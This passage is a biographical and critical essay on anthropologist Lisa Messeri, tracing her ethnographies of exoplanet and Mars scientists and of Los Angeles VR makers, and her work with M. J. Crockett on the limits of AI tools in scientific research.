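# Lisa Messeri: from the anthropology of space science and virtual reality to the critique of AI in research

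## Training at MIT and the study of planetary scientists, to 2017

Lisa Messeri is an anthropologist of science and technology at Yale University who studies how expert communities work and what they hope for. She has written books on planetary scientists and on virtual reality developers. In debates about AI, she is known mainly for a 2024 paper in *Nature* in which she and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more but understand less.

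Messeri's method is ethnography, in which a researcher spends a long period with a community, observes and interviews its members, and then writes an interpretive account of them. Most of the observing is participant observation, in which the researcher takes on a role in the group. Anthropologists became known for doing this in places far from their own universities, but Messeri did it in offices and computer laboratories. Her work also belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines science and technology as social activities with a history. An STS scholar in a laboratory usually lets the scientists decide whether a result is right and asks how they came to agree on it, including which graphs persuaded them, who taught them to read those graphs, and what they left out of the published paper.

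### From engineering to anthropology

Messeri earned a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering at MIT in 2004. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2017), she recalled loving the subject's mathematics and physics but caring less for engineers' daily work. In her final year she took an introductory course in the history of science and was startled that science, "this objective thing", had a history. She worked in science policy for a couple of years, then returned to MIT for a doctorate.

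Messeri did her doctorate in MIT's program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology and Society (HASTS). According to the MIT notice *HASTS Dissertation Defense Tomorrow* (Gardner, 2011), she defended her dissertation on 2 August 2011. The anthropologist Stefan Helmreich chaired her committee, and the other members were David Mindell, a historian of engineering and professor of aeronautics; David Kaiser, a historian of science who also taught physics; and the anthropologist Graham Jones. Helmreich had written ethnographies of artificial-life programmers and of marine microbiologists. Messeri credits his social theory course, which she took in her first year, with changing the kind of scholar she wanted to be.

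Messeri's first paper in the field, published in *Social Studies of Science* in 2010, was about Pluto's reclassification as a "dwarf planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union had adopted a definition under which a planet must be round, orbit the Sun, and be large enough to have captured or thrown out the debris near its orbit. Pluto fails the last test. Messeri returned to the episode in her dissertation, *Placing Outer Space* (2011), where she points out that the committee could not write a definition without favouring some scientific interests over others. "Planet" was also a cultural object, and she notes that astronomers worried aloud about schoolchildren losing a favourite one.

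She also noticed how little the ruling changed. Scientists who study Pluto still called themselves planetary scientists. Exoplanets, the planets of other stars, do not meet the definition because they do not orbit the Sun, but astronomers call them planets without hesitation. The ruling did not end the argument either. *Pluto is a planet again, or not, who cares* (2014), written by a fellow graduate of the MIT program for American Science, describes a forum at Harvard's Center for Astrophysics where the audience heard three rival positions and chose, by voice vote, the one that counted Pluto as a planet.

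After her doctorate, Messeri held a fellowship at the University of Pennsylvania, where she was turning her dissertation into a book, according to transmediale's *Lisa Messeri*. By October 2014 she was at the University of Virginia, where she taught in the engineering school, which has its own STS program. The university's *Space and Place* lists courses in engineering, in ethics and society, and in the anthropology of outer space. She still held that post in March 2017, before moving to Yale.

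### Four sites and four kinds of place-making

In *Placing Outer Space*, published in September 2016, Messeri (2016) examines why planetary scientists spend their careers on objects they will never visit, yet talk about them as somewhere one could be. She calls what they do place-making, the work of turning data about a planet into a place with human meaning. Geographers often treat "space" as empty and the same everywhere, and "place" as a portion of it that means something to someone. Messeri argues that planetary scientists keep turning space into place as part of their research, and would do so even without a public audience.

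Messeri raises an objection to treating planets as places, drawing on the philosopher Edward Casey, who holds that nobody can know or sense a place except by being in it. If so, Mars is not a place for anyone. She replies that telescopes, satellites and surface robots give scientists enough of a remote presence to perceive a planet without standing on it. Her argument depends on that presence being enough, and her fieldwork is best read as an attempt to show what it consists of.

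New Books Network's *Lisa Messeri, "Placing Outer Space"* says Messeri did 15 months of participant observation in 2009 and 2010. Her dissertation gives 18 months in its abstract, but the stays it dates run from May 2009 to July 2010, or 15 months. She began at MIT with the astronomer Sara Seager's exoplanet group. Her engineering degree qualified her for undergraduate-level research, so she joined two undergraduates on a summer project. In the autumn she watched Seager train graduate students. The place-making here is "visualizing", in which members of the group learn to see exoplanets in graphs because they cannot see the planets themselves.

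From February to July 2010, Messeri was an unpaid intern at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where she joined a handful of computer scientists and one planetary scientist who called themselves the Mapmakers. They were building a high-resolution, three-dimensional map of Mars for WorldWide Telescope, a Microsoft program in which users fly through a virtual universe. The science was beyond her, so she produced two guided tours of the map, storyboarding them with NASA scientists and then working with Microsoft's technicians. This work got her into the meetings and email threads. When she asked scientists what the maps had changed for them, they talked about getting the lay of the land and being able to imagine standing on the surface, which she calls "mapping".

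The other two stays were short. From 18 to 23 March 2010 she went with the Yale astronomer Debra Fischer to the Cerro Tololo observatory in Chile, where Fischer was searching for planets around the two Sun-like stars of Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to ours. Messeri describes the night sky there with some rapture, then admits she had gone outside only to stay awake. The observing took place in a dim room with a linoleum floor and about a dozen monitors.

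Messeri calls the place-making in Chile "inhabiting", in two senses. Astronomers want to find a habitable planet, which in the basic definition is one at the right distance from its star for liquid water on the surface. They also inhabit their observatories, though less and less. NASA's Kepler telescope, launched in 2009 to watch 100,000 stars for planets, trails the Earth around the Sun, and nobody goes there to observe. Messeri found that astronomers kept insisting on the value of being at the observatory even as their work required it less.

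For "narrating" she spent two weeks at the Mars Desert Research Station in Utah, on a field trip led by NASA's Carol Stoker. The Mars Society, a group that campaigns for Mars exploration, runs the station as a simulation. Crews live in a cylindrical habitat and put on spacesuits to go outdoors. Messeri's crew was testing a drill that might go on a later mission, so the simulation included real engineering. People turn the desert into Mars by telling stories about geological history and the American West, and stories drawn from science fiction. In their review *An Anthropology of Outer Space*, Irina Popravko and Ivan Tchalakov highlight Messeri's phrase "double exposure" for the way the crew lives in Utah and on Mars at once.

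### From a dip in starlight to a "world"

The MIT material is the easiest to check against numbers. Seager's preferred way of finding planets is the transit method. When a planet passes between its star and the telescope, it blocks light in proportion to the area of its disc, so

fraction of light lost = (radius of planet ÷ radius of star)²

Earth's radius is about 6,370 km and the Sun's is about 696,000 km. The ratio is 0.00915, and its square is 0.000084, so Earth dims the Sun by about 0.008%, or 84 parts per million, when it crosses in front of it. Jupiter, which is eleven times wider than Earth, would dim it by 1%. A distant astronomer watching the Sun would see Earth's dip once a year, for thirteen hours at most.

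Messeri uses the name "planetary pipeline" for the four steps that lead from a dip in a star's light to a world. Scientists and their machines collect photons, process the data, model the planet, and finally imagine it as a world.

She spent most of her summer processing data from CoRoT, a French space telescope. Along with starlight, the data contained traces of the satellite's orbit, interference from the Earth, and cosmic rays. The CoRoT team had reported that 80% of the stars vary in brightness, but not how fast. Seager, who was designing her own telescopes to look for Earth-sized planets, wanted to know how many vary over the hours that a transit takes, because a star whose brightness varies by more than 84 parts per million in that time can completely hide the transit of an Earth-sized planet. The undergraduates never got to the answer because cleaning the data used up their time.

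They did learn how much of the data cleaning rests on habit. One visiting expert preferred a particular filter because a former boss had introduced her to it, which exasperated Seager, a theorist. Another visitor had used a filter that Seager thought unnecessary. When he showed her the filtered curve, she exclaimed that she could see the transit. Messeri treats this as a small piece of training, in which one scientist teaches another what to see.

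If the dip survives scrutiny, it gives the planet's size only as a fraction of the star's, so astronomers need the star's radius from another source. Repeated dips give the length of the planet's year, from which astronomers can work out its distance from the star. To find the mass, they also need the Doppler method, which measures how the star moves as the planet pulls on it. Size and mass together give an average density. At this point astronomers know the planet only as a few numbers, which don't show whether it has air, water or solid ground.

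The case of GJ 1214b showed that a planet's mass and radius may not be enough to determine what it is made of. Its discovery made headlines in December 2009. *Wired* called it the most Earth-like planet yet found outside the Solar System, and *The New York Times* suggested "Steam World". Its discoverer, David Charbonneau of Harvard, had argued that it was mostly water. Messeri had spent the autumn watching Seager and a graduate student, Leslie Rogers, model the planet's interior from Charbonneau's unpublished data. Its mass and radius lie between those of the rocky planets and those of ice giants like Neptune. Three quite different compositions fitted the data: a planet that had kept an envelope of hydrogen and helium from its birth, one of ice and rock wrapped in water vapour, and a rocky one with a thin layer of hydrogen. Rogers and Seager concluded that they could limit the possibilities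 but not choose among them.

So the "world" has to come from something besides the measurements, and Messeri finds much of it in language. In their drafts, Rogers and Seager called the three candidates "Mini-Neptune", "Water Planet" and "Super-Earth". In meetings, astronomers talked about an exoplanet's spring months, or put its hot spot "down wind" of where one would expect it. Messeri also describes two papers, from 2003 and 2004, that independently proposed much the same kind of liquid-covered planet. The paper that called them "ocean-planets" became widely cited, while the one that called them "volatile-rich planets" received little attention. While talking to Messeri, the neglected paper's author decided that the name was to blame. That is plausible, but the papers may have differed in other ways that mattered, and a disappointed author is not an impartial judge.

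The best evidence that place is a way of *knowing* comes from cases where scientists drew on familiar planets. Rogers and Seager settled on their three cases partly by intuition, thinking about Earth and Neptune, and found the methodical justification afterwards. Nikku Madhusudhan, another of Seager's students, needed a formula for how temperature changes with pressure in an exoplanet's atmosphere. He plotted the curves for Earth and the four giant planets on one graph, saw that they looked alike, and wrote an equation that fitted them all. Critics said that the equation had no physical basis. He answered by showing how well it matched the Solar System.

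But in both cases the astronomers used the familiar planets as comparison data, which requires much less than imagining oneself on the surface. Some of Messeri's own interviews are evidence against her on this point. She asked Madhusudhan what he pictured when he heard a certain planet's name, and he laughed: "Nothing, it's a name." Seager told her that what a planet looks like *is* a transit light curve. A referee also complained that the GJ 1214b paper relied too heavily on Solar System analogies, so in the published version "Mini-Neptune" became "Gas-Ice-Rock Planet with Primordial Gas Envelope". A sceptic could conclude that the astronomers manage well without a place in mind, and invoke worlds when they need an audience or a reason to keep going. Messeri's reading is that analogy shaped the research early on and the authors then removed it. Her reading is more convincing for the choice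 of the three cases, since she was in the room. Whether it holds for the whole field is harder to say from one research group, and she describes her own access as a small slice of planetary science.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers mostly liked *Placing Outer Space*. Shindell (2017), a curator of planetary science at the Smithsonian, welcomed an account centred on people, which is hard to write when robots do so much of the visible exploring. Janet Vertesi, who had done fieldwork with the Mars rover teams, praised Messeri in *American Anthropologist* for writing a book that outsiders could follow.

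The disagreements were about politics. People often talk about Mars in terms of frontiers and colonies, and Genovese (2017), in a review of *Placing Outer Space*, thought Messeri's handling of this language was one of the book's strengths. At the Utah station, Messeri observes that the frontier story people tell about Mars "notably lacks natives and slavery". At Ames, she is wary when the Mapmakers describe their free maps as democratising, because empires have long used maps and talk of democracy together.

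Two readers commented under the review that the story lacks natives because Mars has none. Their objection is fair, but it partly misses Messeri's argument. She is criticising a story about the American West, which did have inhabitants, and space advocates leave them out when they borrow it. The emptiness of Mars only makes the West a worse comparison. The readers do have a point about harm, though, because if no one lives on Mars, it is less clear whom the story hurts. Genovese answers that it teaches scientists to think of past conquest as normal, which is possible, but the review offers no evidence that this happens.

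Popravko and Tchalakov make a more careful objection, that Messeri ties exploration too closely to its modern colonial form, which prepares the way for industry and armies. They suggest that communities might settle space in a "non-imperial" way, and cite the Polynesians in the Pacific, the ancient Greek colonies, and the Quakers and Puritans in America. The Polynesian example is good because many of those islands were uninhabited, but the Puritans are a strange choice because Indigenous people already lived in New England.

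In *Placing Outer Space by Lisa Messeri*, published in Society and Space, Julie Klinger, who has written on mining and the politics of space, asks whether making remote planets feel close might fool people into counting on a "Backup Earth" while conditions on this one get worse. She notes that Messeri does not address the question. Messeri's informants assume that exploration is good, and Messeri chose to study their practices without challenging that belief.

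One reviewer praises the book's politics while another finds them missing, because they are looking at different things. Messeri criticises the language people use about Mars, but she does not ask whether the search for another Earth is worth doing. She comes closest when she hopes that the scientists' planetary imagination "might be turned inward" and help people to grasp Earth's own environmental and political crises, a hope Mandel quotes with approval in *Three Cheers for Pioneers*. Klinger wanted an argument there. An ethnographer has a decent reason for holding back, since it is hard to show how people think while telling them that they are wrong. Still, *Placing Outer Space* gives readers little help in deciding whether astronomers should imagine a dip in starlight as a world, though it explains very well how they do so.

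## Yale and the study of virtual reality in Los Angeles, 2017 to 2024

Messeri moved to Yale partway through her second large project, a study of people in Los Angeles who made virtual reality (VR). A Breakthrough Institute profile from her earlier years at Yale lists her as an assistant professor of sociocultural anthropology. By 2025 she was an associate professor and the anthropology department's director of graduate studies, according to MIT HASTS's *Lisa Messeri PhD '11 wins Gregory Bateson Book Prize* (2025). She also lists an affiliation with Yale's Program in the History of Science and Medicine. She was still an associate professor when she spoke on a panel for Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI*, which cites a 2026 article.

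### How the project began

A VR headset surrounds the wearer with a filmed or computer-made scene. After Facebook bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, Messeri kept reading that VR changed what it meant to be in a place. This caught her attention because she was finishing a book about how scientists turn planets into places. A radio programme featuring a TED talk by the filmmaker Chris Milk drew her in. Milk called VR the "ultimate empathy machine", a device that makes viewers feel what another person's life is like. Messeri distrusted promises that a technology would fix a social problem, and wanted to know how people had come to believe this one. She says in *Landmark Anthropological Field Study of VR*, a 2024 interview with Kent Bye on the Voices of VR podcast, that she chose the subject overnight and then spent ten years on it.

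She was then at the University of Virginia, where the only person she could find working on VR was the perceptual psychologist Denny Proffitt. She spent about a year around his laboratory. Whenever she heard someone mention the empathy machine, she looked up where they worked, and it was always Los Angeles. She had expected to go to Silicon Valley, but she had done fieldwork there before and felt she already knew how to tell that story.

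Accounts differ on when Messeri did the fieldwork for *In the Land of the Unreal*. Burcar (2025), in *Improving the World through Digital Realms*, writes that Messeri moved to Los Angeles around 2016. Messeri says she spent a month in the summer of 2016 travelling between the Bay Area and Los Angeles to make contacts, then applied to the National Science Foundation, which funded the project. She says a job change delayed the main fieldwork until 2018, the year also given on her web page for the book.

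In 2016 people in Los Angeles were holding one meetup after another about empathy. By the time Messeri came back, critics had attacked the idea, and many of those still making empathy pieces were uneasy about the word. The gap let her see the belief both near its peak and in decline.

Her proposal had also included fieldwork inside virtual worlds, as the anthropologist Tom Boellstorff had done in Second Life, but she dropped that part. She studied cinematic VR, which one person experiences alone, and the people who made it. She told Helmreich, who had chaired her dissertation committee and interviewed her when the book came out, that all the social life she studied took place outside the headset. She went to enthusiasts' meetings, took courses at a VR company called Upload, and worked in studios that would take her.

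### Why Los Angeles

*In the Land of the Unreal* (Messeri, 2024) describes three "fantasies" that held the community together. The first was about Los Angeles, the second about becoming someone else, and the third about who would run the industry.

Bye disliked the word "fantasy" because it suggested delusion, and he sometimes replaced it with "potential" while reading. Messeri answered that fantasies are real in the sense that people act on them. She uses the word for futures people hope for, including some that never happen.

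Messeri calls Los Angeles's contribution to VR its "technological terroir", after the winemakers' word for the effect of soil and climate on a grape. It includes Hollywood and the region's aerospace and military industries, which have long worked with the studios. When the first commercial push for VR failed in Silicon Valley in the 1990s, several of its engineers moved to the University of Southern California (USC), where a laboratory could get Defense Department money for a technology that also interested people in film.

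Messeri traces the history of VR through its content, rather than through headsets as histories usually do, and this leads her to the journalist Nonny de la Peña. At USC, de la Peña made *Hunger in LA*, which reconstructs a real event and places the viewer near a diabetic man who has fallen unconscious. The Sundance film festival invited the piece in 2012. The laboratory would not let its $50,000 headset travel, so an intern named Palmer Luckey and others built a portable one. Months later Luckey launched Oculus. Milk was among the filmmakers who visited de la Peña at USC, and his famous phrase adapts a remark by the film critic Roger Ebert, who had called film an empathy machine.

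Messeri first assumed that the empathy machine was Silicon Valley public relations, but this history changed her mind. She overstates somewhat when she calls de la Peña "the start of it", since Luckey was already building headsets and women artists had worked in VR long before. But she makes a good case that the empathy claim came from film and journalism.

The makers had their own reasons to distance themselves from Silicon Valley. In March 2018 the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook users' data, and the backlash against technology companies grew during Messeri's year of fieldwork. People in Los Angeles could present themselves as storytellers who would use the technology better. Messeri concedes that the differences between the two places are subtle and that she was slow to notice them.

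### Mars in a motion chair

Messeri was a scholar-in-residence at the Technicolor Experience Center, which gave her a close view of Hollywood that anthropologists rarely get. Technicolor had made its money developing film and delivering prints to cinemas, until digital projection shrank that business. MESA's *'Technicolor Experience Center' Opens To Push The Boundaries Of Immersive Content* describes the centre's task as developing content and technology for VR and similar media. Marcie Jastrow, the head of the centre who let Messeri in, came from post-production, the editing, colour and sound work that follows a shoot.

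The centre was making *Mars Home Planet*, which Jastrow explained to Bye in March 2019 in *Reflecting on the Technicolor Experience Center & Mars Home Planet*. The project began as a way to show architects that they could put a drawing into a game engine, the software that draws a scene as the viewer moves, and let clients look around a building before it was built. With Nvidia and HP, the centre asked the public to design things for a settlement on Mars, and ended up with 450 designs. But the designs looked fantastical in three dimensions, so Jastrow turned the project into a ride. Viewers would sit in a moving chair, because newcomers could not manage hand controllers and the chair reduced nausea.

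Because a ride needed a story, the team spent a day with people from NASA on "worldbuilding", working out an imaginary world before deciding what happens in it, and asked why anyone would choose the hard life of a Martian. Messeri joined the workshops. When she read a draft script full of references to "colonizing" Mars, she explained what the word implied about who belongs where, and the team rewrote the script. Eight years earlier, at the Utah station, she had only recorded that kind of language.

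Jastrow's larger promise was that museums would create a market for VR. She told Bye that there were 54,000 museums in the world, some with as many as 750,000 visitors, and that museum visitors already paid extra for special attractions. Eight chairs in each museum would give VR an audience and the studios a reason to make more of it. But most of the centre's staff lost their jobs in 2019.

Eagle (2025), in a review of *In the Land of the Unreal*, takes the episode as a case of people being too enthusiastic to see that the market was small. On this reading, Messeri shows how living in the capital of entertainment misled VR makers into thinking that only they could make the medium succeed. But Jastrow complained in her interview that it was hard to work in an industry with "nothing to sell", that consumers did not know what VR was, and that headset companies were not telling them. So by early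 2019, at least, she saw the problem clearly and had a plan for it. Messeri later said that Jastrow felt she had lacked good-faith partners, and that the studios were wary because they had lost money on 3D. Those problems could have caused a VR business to fail in any city.

### What the empathy machine was supposed to do

According to the claim that VR creates empathy, the headset makes viewers feel that they are somewhere else, this makes them feel what the people there feel, and that feeling makes them treat those people better. Messeri mostly accepts the first step. She compares VR to a film set, whose front lets a visitor imagine a mansion although there is only scaffolding behind it. VR can help a viewer imagine being in a refugee camp, but the viewer has not lived a refugee's life and can take the headset off.

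The last step has a different weakness, which Proffitt pointed out to her around 2015. A viewer who has cared intensely for ten minutes may feel they have accomplished something, and do nothing. Messeri adds that a film about a Syrian refugee can take the place of meeting one. The subjects of the early pieces also had little say in the story, though she credits the studios with fixing this quickly once critics complained.

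Messeri found some work in the genre powerful, including *Traveling While Black*. It seats the viewer in a diner while the mother of Tamir Rice, a Black boy whom police shot dead, talks about losing him. Messeri, who is white, thought it worked because it made her a witness without pretending to make her Black. Hers is the response of one well-prepared viewer, and it doesn't show how the piece affects other people.

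Her most hopeful case is Embodied Labs, a company that trains people who care for the elderly. Its founder, Carrie Shaw, had a mother with early-onset Alzheimer's disease. According to Embodied Labs' *About Us*, Shaw could not get caregivers to understand her mother's impaired vision until she altered a pair of glasses to imitate it. The company's VR pieces similarly imitate other conditions of old age, and Generations' *Empathy Understanding Through Shared Experiences* reports that the company's staff first ask customers what training they need.

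These viewers go back to work among the people the piece is about, so they can use what they learn. Foxman's (2024) review of *In the Land of the Unreal* quotes a passage in which Messeri values empathy here as "a catalyst" for other ways of caring for one's community. This is a sensible distinction. A year of watching the company could not show whether the patients got better care. That would require comparing caregivers who had the training with those who did not.

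### Women as VR's natural leaders

Messeri had never met so many women in a technical field or heard so often that women would lead one. The #MeToo movement against sexual harassment had just shaken Hollywood, and people hoped that VR could avoid the habits of both film and technology companies.

Some of the reasons they gave were biological. Jacki Ford Morie, a VR pioneer who was vice-president of education at Upload, argued that women were suited to an immersive medium because they had evolved as gatherers, who had to find their way through their surroundings. Messeri objects that such praise keeps the division between men and women that had shut women out, and leaves no room for anyone who doesn't fit it. Foxman cites Messeri's account of Upload as her main example of how the VR industry recruited women while still stereotyping and mistreating them.

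A more practical reason was that a new field has fewer gatekeepers, and Messeri saw some truth in this. Women who had been assistants in film became producers in VR quite quickly. Storytellers and actresses gained status for skills they already had, and began to call themselves "women in tech", a label Messeri had taken at MIT to mean programmers and engineers.

But few of them made much money. Luckey sold Oculus to Facebook, and Milk moved from empathy to fitness apps and sold his company to Facebook too. After her centre closed, Jastrow returned to conventional production and then built a virtual world for the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu.

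When people asked Messeri whether women really were leading VR, she used to say that the question was irrelevant because she was studying what the belief made people do. That's reasonable when describing the belief. But she concludes that the hope failed because institutions did not change and the rewards went mostly to men, which is a claim about who held power. Whether women were leading VR matters a good deal to that claim, and a count of founders, funding and sales would have helped.

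### The unreal

Messeri took the word "unreal" in her title from a tour of Paramount, where the guide played a clip from a 1961 Jerry Lewis film that introduces Hollywood as the "land of the real and the unreal". She defines the unreal as holding an "extraordinary rendering of reality" in tension with an everyday one. For example, someone in a headset experiences standing on a cliff while knowing they are in an office, and enjoys being aware of both. She thinks people have always lived in different realities, and she uses "the unreal" to describe the moments when they can't ignore this.

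She also applies the term to American politics. In 2018 many liberals could not reconcile the Trump administration's "alternative facts" with the world they knew, and VR makers hoped to bring people back to a common reality by showing them one another's lives. The makers accepted that people's realities differ, yet expected one experience, designed by one team, to reunite them. Messeri calls this the paradox of unreality. Even if the experience moves the viewer, it does not change the institutions and the distribution of money that make people's lives so different. She holds that no social problem has an exclusively technological fix.

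She goes further, and says that returning to belief in a single reality would deprive people of the imagination they need to build a better world. This is the least convincing part of the argument, because it doesn't distinguish differences in experience from disputes about facts. A nurse and a film producer live in different worlds that nobody needs to merge, but the question of who won the 2020 election has one answer. Messeri opens and closes the book with the attack on the US Capitol of 6 January 2021, which was about that factual question. Bye told her that it is hard to stay open to every perspective when some people are lying, and she did not really answer the objection.

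### The reviews, and the limits of one city

The book won the 2025 Gregory Bateson Prize. In the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Lisa Messeri Awarded the 2025 Gregory Bateson Book Prize* (2025), the jury praised her for investigating the makers' ambition instead of dismissing it. Eagle most admired the chapters on Technicolor and Embodied Labs, and his main complaint was about the others. He found a lot of theory and Messeri's own impressions of Los Angeles in the first two chapters, but hardly any VR makers. He also thought the book presents de la Peña as a chief culprit in spreading the empathy idea, without the rounded portrait that would explain why she believed in it.

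Messeri addressed part of this in interviews. She told Helmreich that she often aimed her criticism at the structures that make a harmful project look helpful, rather than at individuals, and she argued in her interview with Bye that de la Peña deserved far more credit than she had received. But this praise doesn't provide the portrait Eagle asked for.

Burcar would have liked to hear from ordinary residents of Los Angeles and to learn how making the equipment affects the environment. On the first point, Messeri agrees that somebody should study a technology's users as well as its makers, but thinks this may be too much for one investigator.

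Eagle also warns that readers might finish the book thinking VR is dead, when it continues in games, training and social platforms. Messeri had limited her claims to cinematic VR in one city, so this is a caution for readers more than a fault in her research. Still, it shows how much an ethnographer's findings depend on whom she can reach. An industry where companies fold and people change trades within a year or two has no fixed community to sample. Messeri could follow only the people who gave her access, and most of them were affected by the same downturn.

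She can show from there how people sustained a belief, including who repeated it, what it did for them, and how they behaved when it was attacked. Her claim that Los Angeles made the difference is less well supported, because her earlier fieldwork in Silicon Valley was with NASA's mapmakers, not VR companies, and so gave her no matching study for comparison. She has said she would like others to do the same work in New York, London and Tokyo.

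Messeri applies one lesson from her study of VR to AI. The people she met in 2018 already spoke of VR, blockchain and AI as technologies that would arrive together, and she told Helmreich that much of the book is "a primer" for the arrival of generative AI, which produces text and images. In October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* had asked in a headline whether AI could do empathy better than humans. Messeri advised being wary of tools that replace human labour and social contact, and looking for ones that add to them, as Embodied Labs had tried to do.

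## The collaboration with M. J. Crockett and the Nature paper, 2023 and 2024

M. J. Crockett is a psychologist at Princeton University who studies moral behaviour and previously held posts at Oxford and Yale, according to Dartmouth's *Molly Crockett*. In Mind & Life Podcast's *Changing the World is a Group Project* (2025), Crockett describes going into neuroscience as an ambitious young person because it looked like the most prestigious path. Crockett later became dissatisfied, sensing that some of what people know about themselves does not fit into "a number in a spreadsheet". Crockett continued to use computational methods, though. In work published in 2021, Crockett's research group used machine learning to detect moral outrage in tweets and found that people whose outrage won approval went on to post more of it.

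Messeri and Crockett had been talking for years before they published anything on AI. In Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri recalls that they had been sending each other lofty promises about what AI would do for science. They wanted to write after encountering the claim that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, could replace human subjects in research. Given their conversations, she said, this seemed "wrong-footed". The magazine gives the example of computer scientists who put ChatGPT through Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people believe they are giving a stranger electric shocks. In the simulation, 75% of participants went to 300 volts or more, much as humans had.

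### The letter on predicting replication

Their first joint publication on AI dealt with a different shortcut, predicting from a paper's text whether its findings will replicate. Psychologists usually check a finding by repeating the study with new participants, and many findings fail. A single replication takes 300 days on average, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*. In *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model on the text of 388 papers whose findings other researchers had already tried to replicate, so that it learned which wording went with success. They then applied it to 14,126 papers, nearly everything that six leading psychology journals had published in 20 years. The estimated chance of replication was 55% for personality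 research and 36% for developmental psychology. They hoped that such scores would help researchers decide which studies to repeat by hand.

*The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023), a letter to the same journal, PNAS, disputed this. Crockett led the group, which included Messeri, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, and Xuechunzi Bai, a doctoral student in psychology. Kapoor and Narayanan set out the objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*, published on AI Snake Oil. A training set of 388 papers is very small, and most of the 14,000 papers came from journals and subfields unlike those in the training set. Such models can lose accuracy even when new data differ only slightly from the training data. Wu and her co-authors had suggested using their model for studies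 that are especially hard to repeat, such as those that run for years, but these are the least like the training papers. If funders relied on the scores, researchers would learn to write in the style that scored well.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, rebuilt the model and found 37 duplicate entries in the training data. They also found that its scores rose with the number of nouns in a paper, which has no obvious bearing on whether a finding is true. Accuracy nonetheless rose slightly, from 68% to 70%, when they cleaned the data, so the model had learned something predictive. But they tested it on the same kind of papers it was trained on, so their result doesn't answer the letter's main objection.

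Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*, defended machine learning's significance for replication research. Kapoor and Narayanan, who are not neutral, complained that the reply ignored the substance of their points. Wu, Yang and Uzzi also accused them of "weirdly" citing a Jim Crow law, when they had cited Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, whose subtitle contains the words "New Jim Code". The original study had partly addressed whether the model worked on unfamiliar material, by training it on one subfield and testing it on another. Kapoor and Narayanan thought this test was too easy, because all the training papers had seemed important enough for someone to replicate.

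Evidence from a later public contest partly supports both sides. In the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, teams gave each claim a probability of replicating, and the organisers averaged the squared gap between probability and outcome. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, all fifteen did in the second, and eight of fifteen did in the third, when the claims came from a different replication project, on health behaviour. That drop fits the letter's warning about unfamiliar papers, although the third round had only 41 usable claims. Crockett had told Scientific American that predicting replication from a paper's words was "technically implausible". That now looks too strong, although the teams could use more than the words.

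### Four visions

While the letter criticised one tool, Messeri and Crockett (2024) challenged the hopes behind many such tools in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*. They reviewed recent publications on how AI might improve research (about a hundred papers and other texts, according to HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid*) and sorted what they found into four "visions".

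| Vision | Stage of research | Human limit | What scientists hope AI will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Study design | Too much literature, of uneven quality, and biased readers | Search and summarise it, and suggest hypotheses |
| Surrogate | Data collection | Data that are slow, costly or difficult to get | Generate stand-in data, including the answers of human participants |
| Quant | Data analysis | Datasets too large or complex for people | Sort them and find patterns that people would miss |
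| Arbiter | Peer review | Too many submissions, and biased reviewers | Judge merit and predict which findings will replicate |

The replication model is an Arbiter. Its builders had said in an abstract for Metascience 2019 that an earlier version did not show the biases common to human reviewers, a kind of promise Messeri and Crockett encountered repeatedly. Using AI in one of these roles can also create a need for it in others. Surrogates would produce so much data that scientists would need Quants to analyse it, and they would then need Arbiters to judge the resulting papers and Oracles to read them.

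This half of the paper comes from anthropology and STS. Messeri had treated the fantasies of VR makers in Los Angeles much the same way, as futures that people act on whether or not they come true. She and Crockett capitalize the names of the visions to remind readers that people made them and could make others. But the survey is an interpretive reading, and they chose the visions most relevant to the risks they wanted to discuss. It shows that prestigious journals were printing these hopes, but not how many scientists share them.

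The Nature paper is not ethnography either. In an interview with Bender and Hanna (2024), in *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, Messeri described how one vision of AI in science had spread. In 2021 Hiroaki Kitano proposed, in a journal where he was editor-in-chief, that AI should be making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. Two years later the US National Academies held a workshop on AI as "an autonomous researcher", and Kitano spoke at it. Messeri said she would love to know how this came about, but that finding out would mean being there and talking to people.

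### Why 97% accuracy does not explain X

Messeri and Crockett then draw on cognitive science. Most of what anyone knows depends on other people, and psychologists have found that people readily mistake others' understanding for their own. They are especially bad at judging how well they can explain something, an error called the illusion of explanatory depth. The paper's example is a scientist who asks an AI Quant to predict a phenomenon X, sees "Accuracy = 97%", and concludes that she understands X.

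Suppose X is a lung disease and a hospital has scans of 1,000 people, half of them ill. Staff scanned 485 of the 500 ill people on a portable machine in the ward, and 485 of the 500 healthy people on a fixed machine in the clinic. A model that detects only which machine made each scan will classify 970 of the 1,000 people correctly, or 97%, without using any information about their lungs. Testing it on new scans from the same hospital won't reveal the problem. If the hospital replaces both machines with one new machine, the model's accuracy will fall to about 50%.

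Even a predictive model without this flaw may explain nothing. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not stop the storm. To explain something, a scientist has to know what produces it, and so what would happen if something changed. Messeri and Crockett borrow the term "prediction–explanation fallacy" for treating a model built for prediction as an explanation. The astronomers Messeri had watched at MIT avoided a similar mistake when they reported that they could not determine from their data what GJ 1214b was made of.

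The 97% is still useful if a doctor needs a quick warning or a researcher wants a hint about where to look, but it is a mistake to stop there. Messeri and Crockett acknowledge that scientists were arguing about prediction and explanation long before AI.

### Two monocultures

Farmers who grow a single crop gain efficiency but risk losing everything to one pest. Messeri and Crockett think AI could affect science similarly in two ways.

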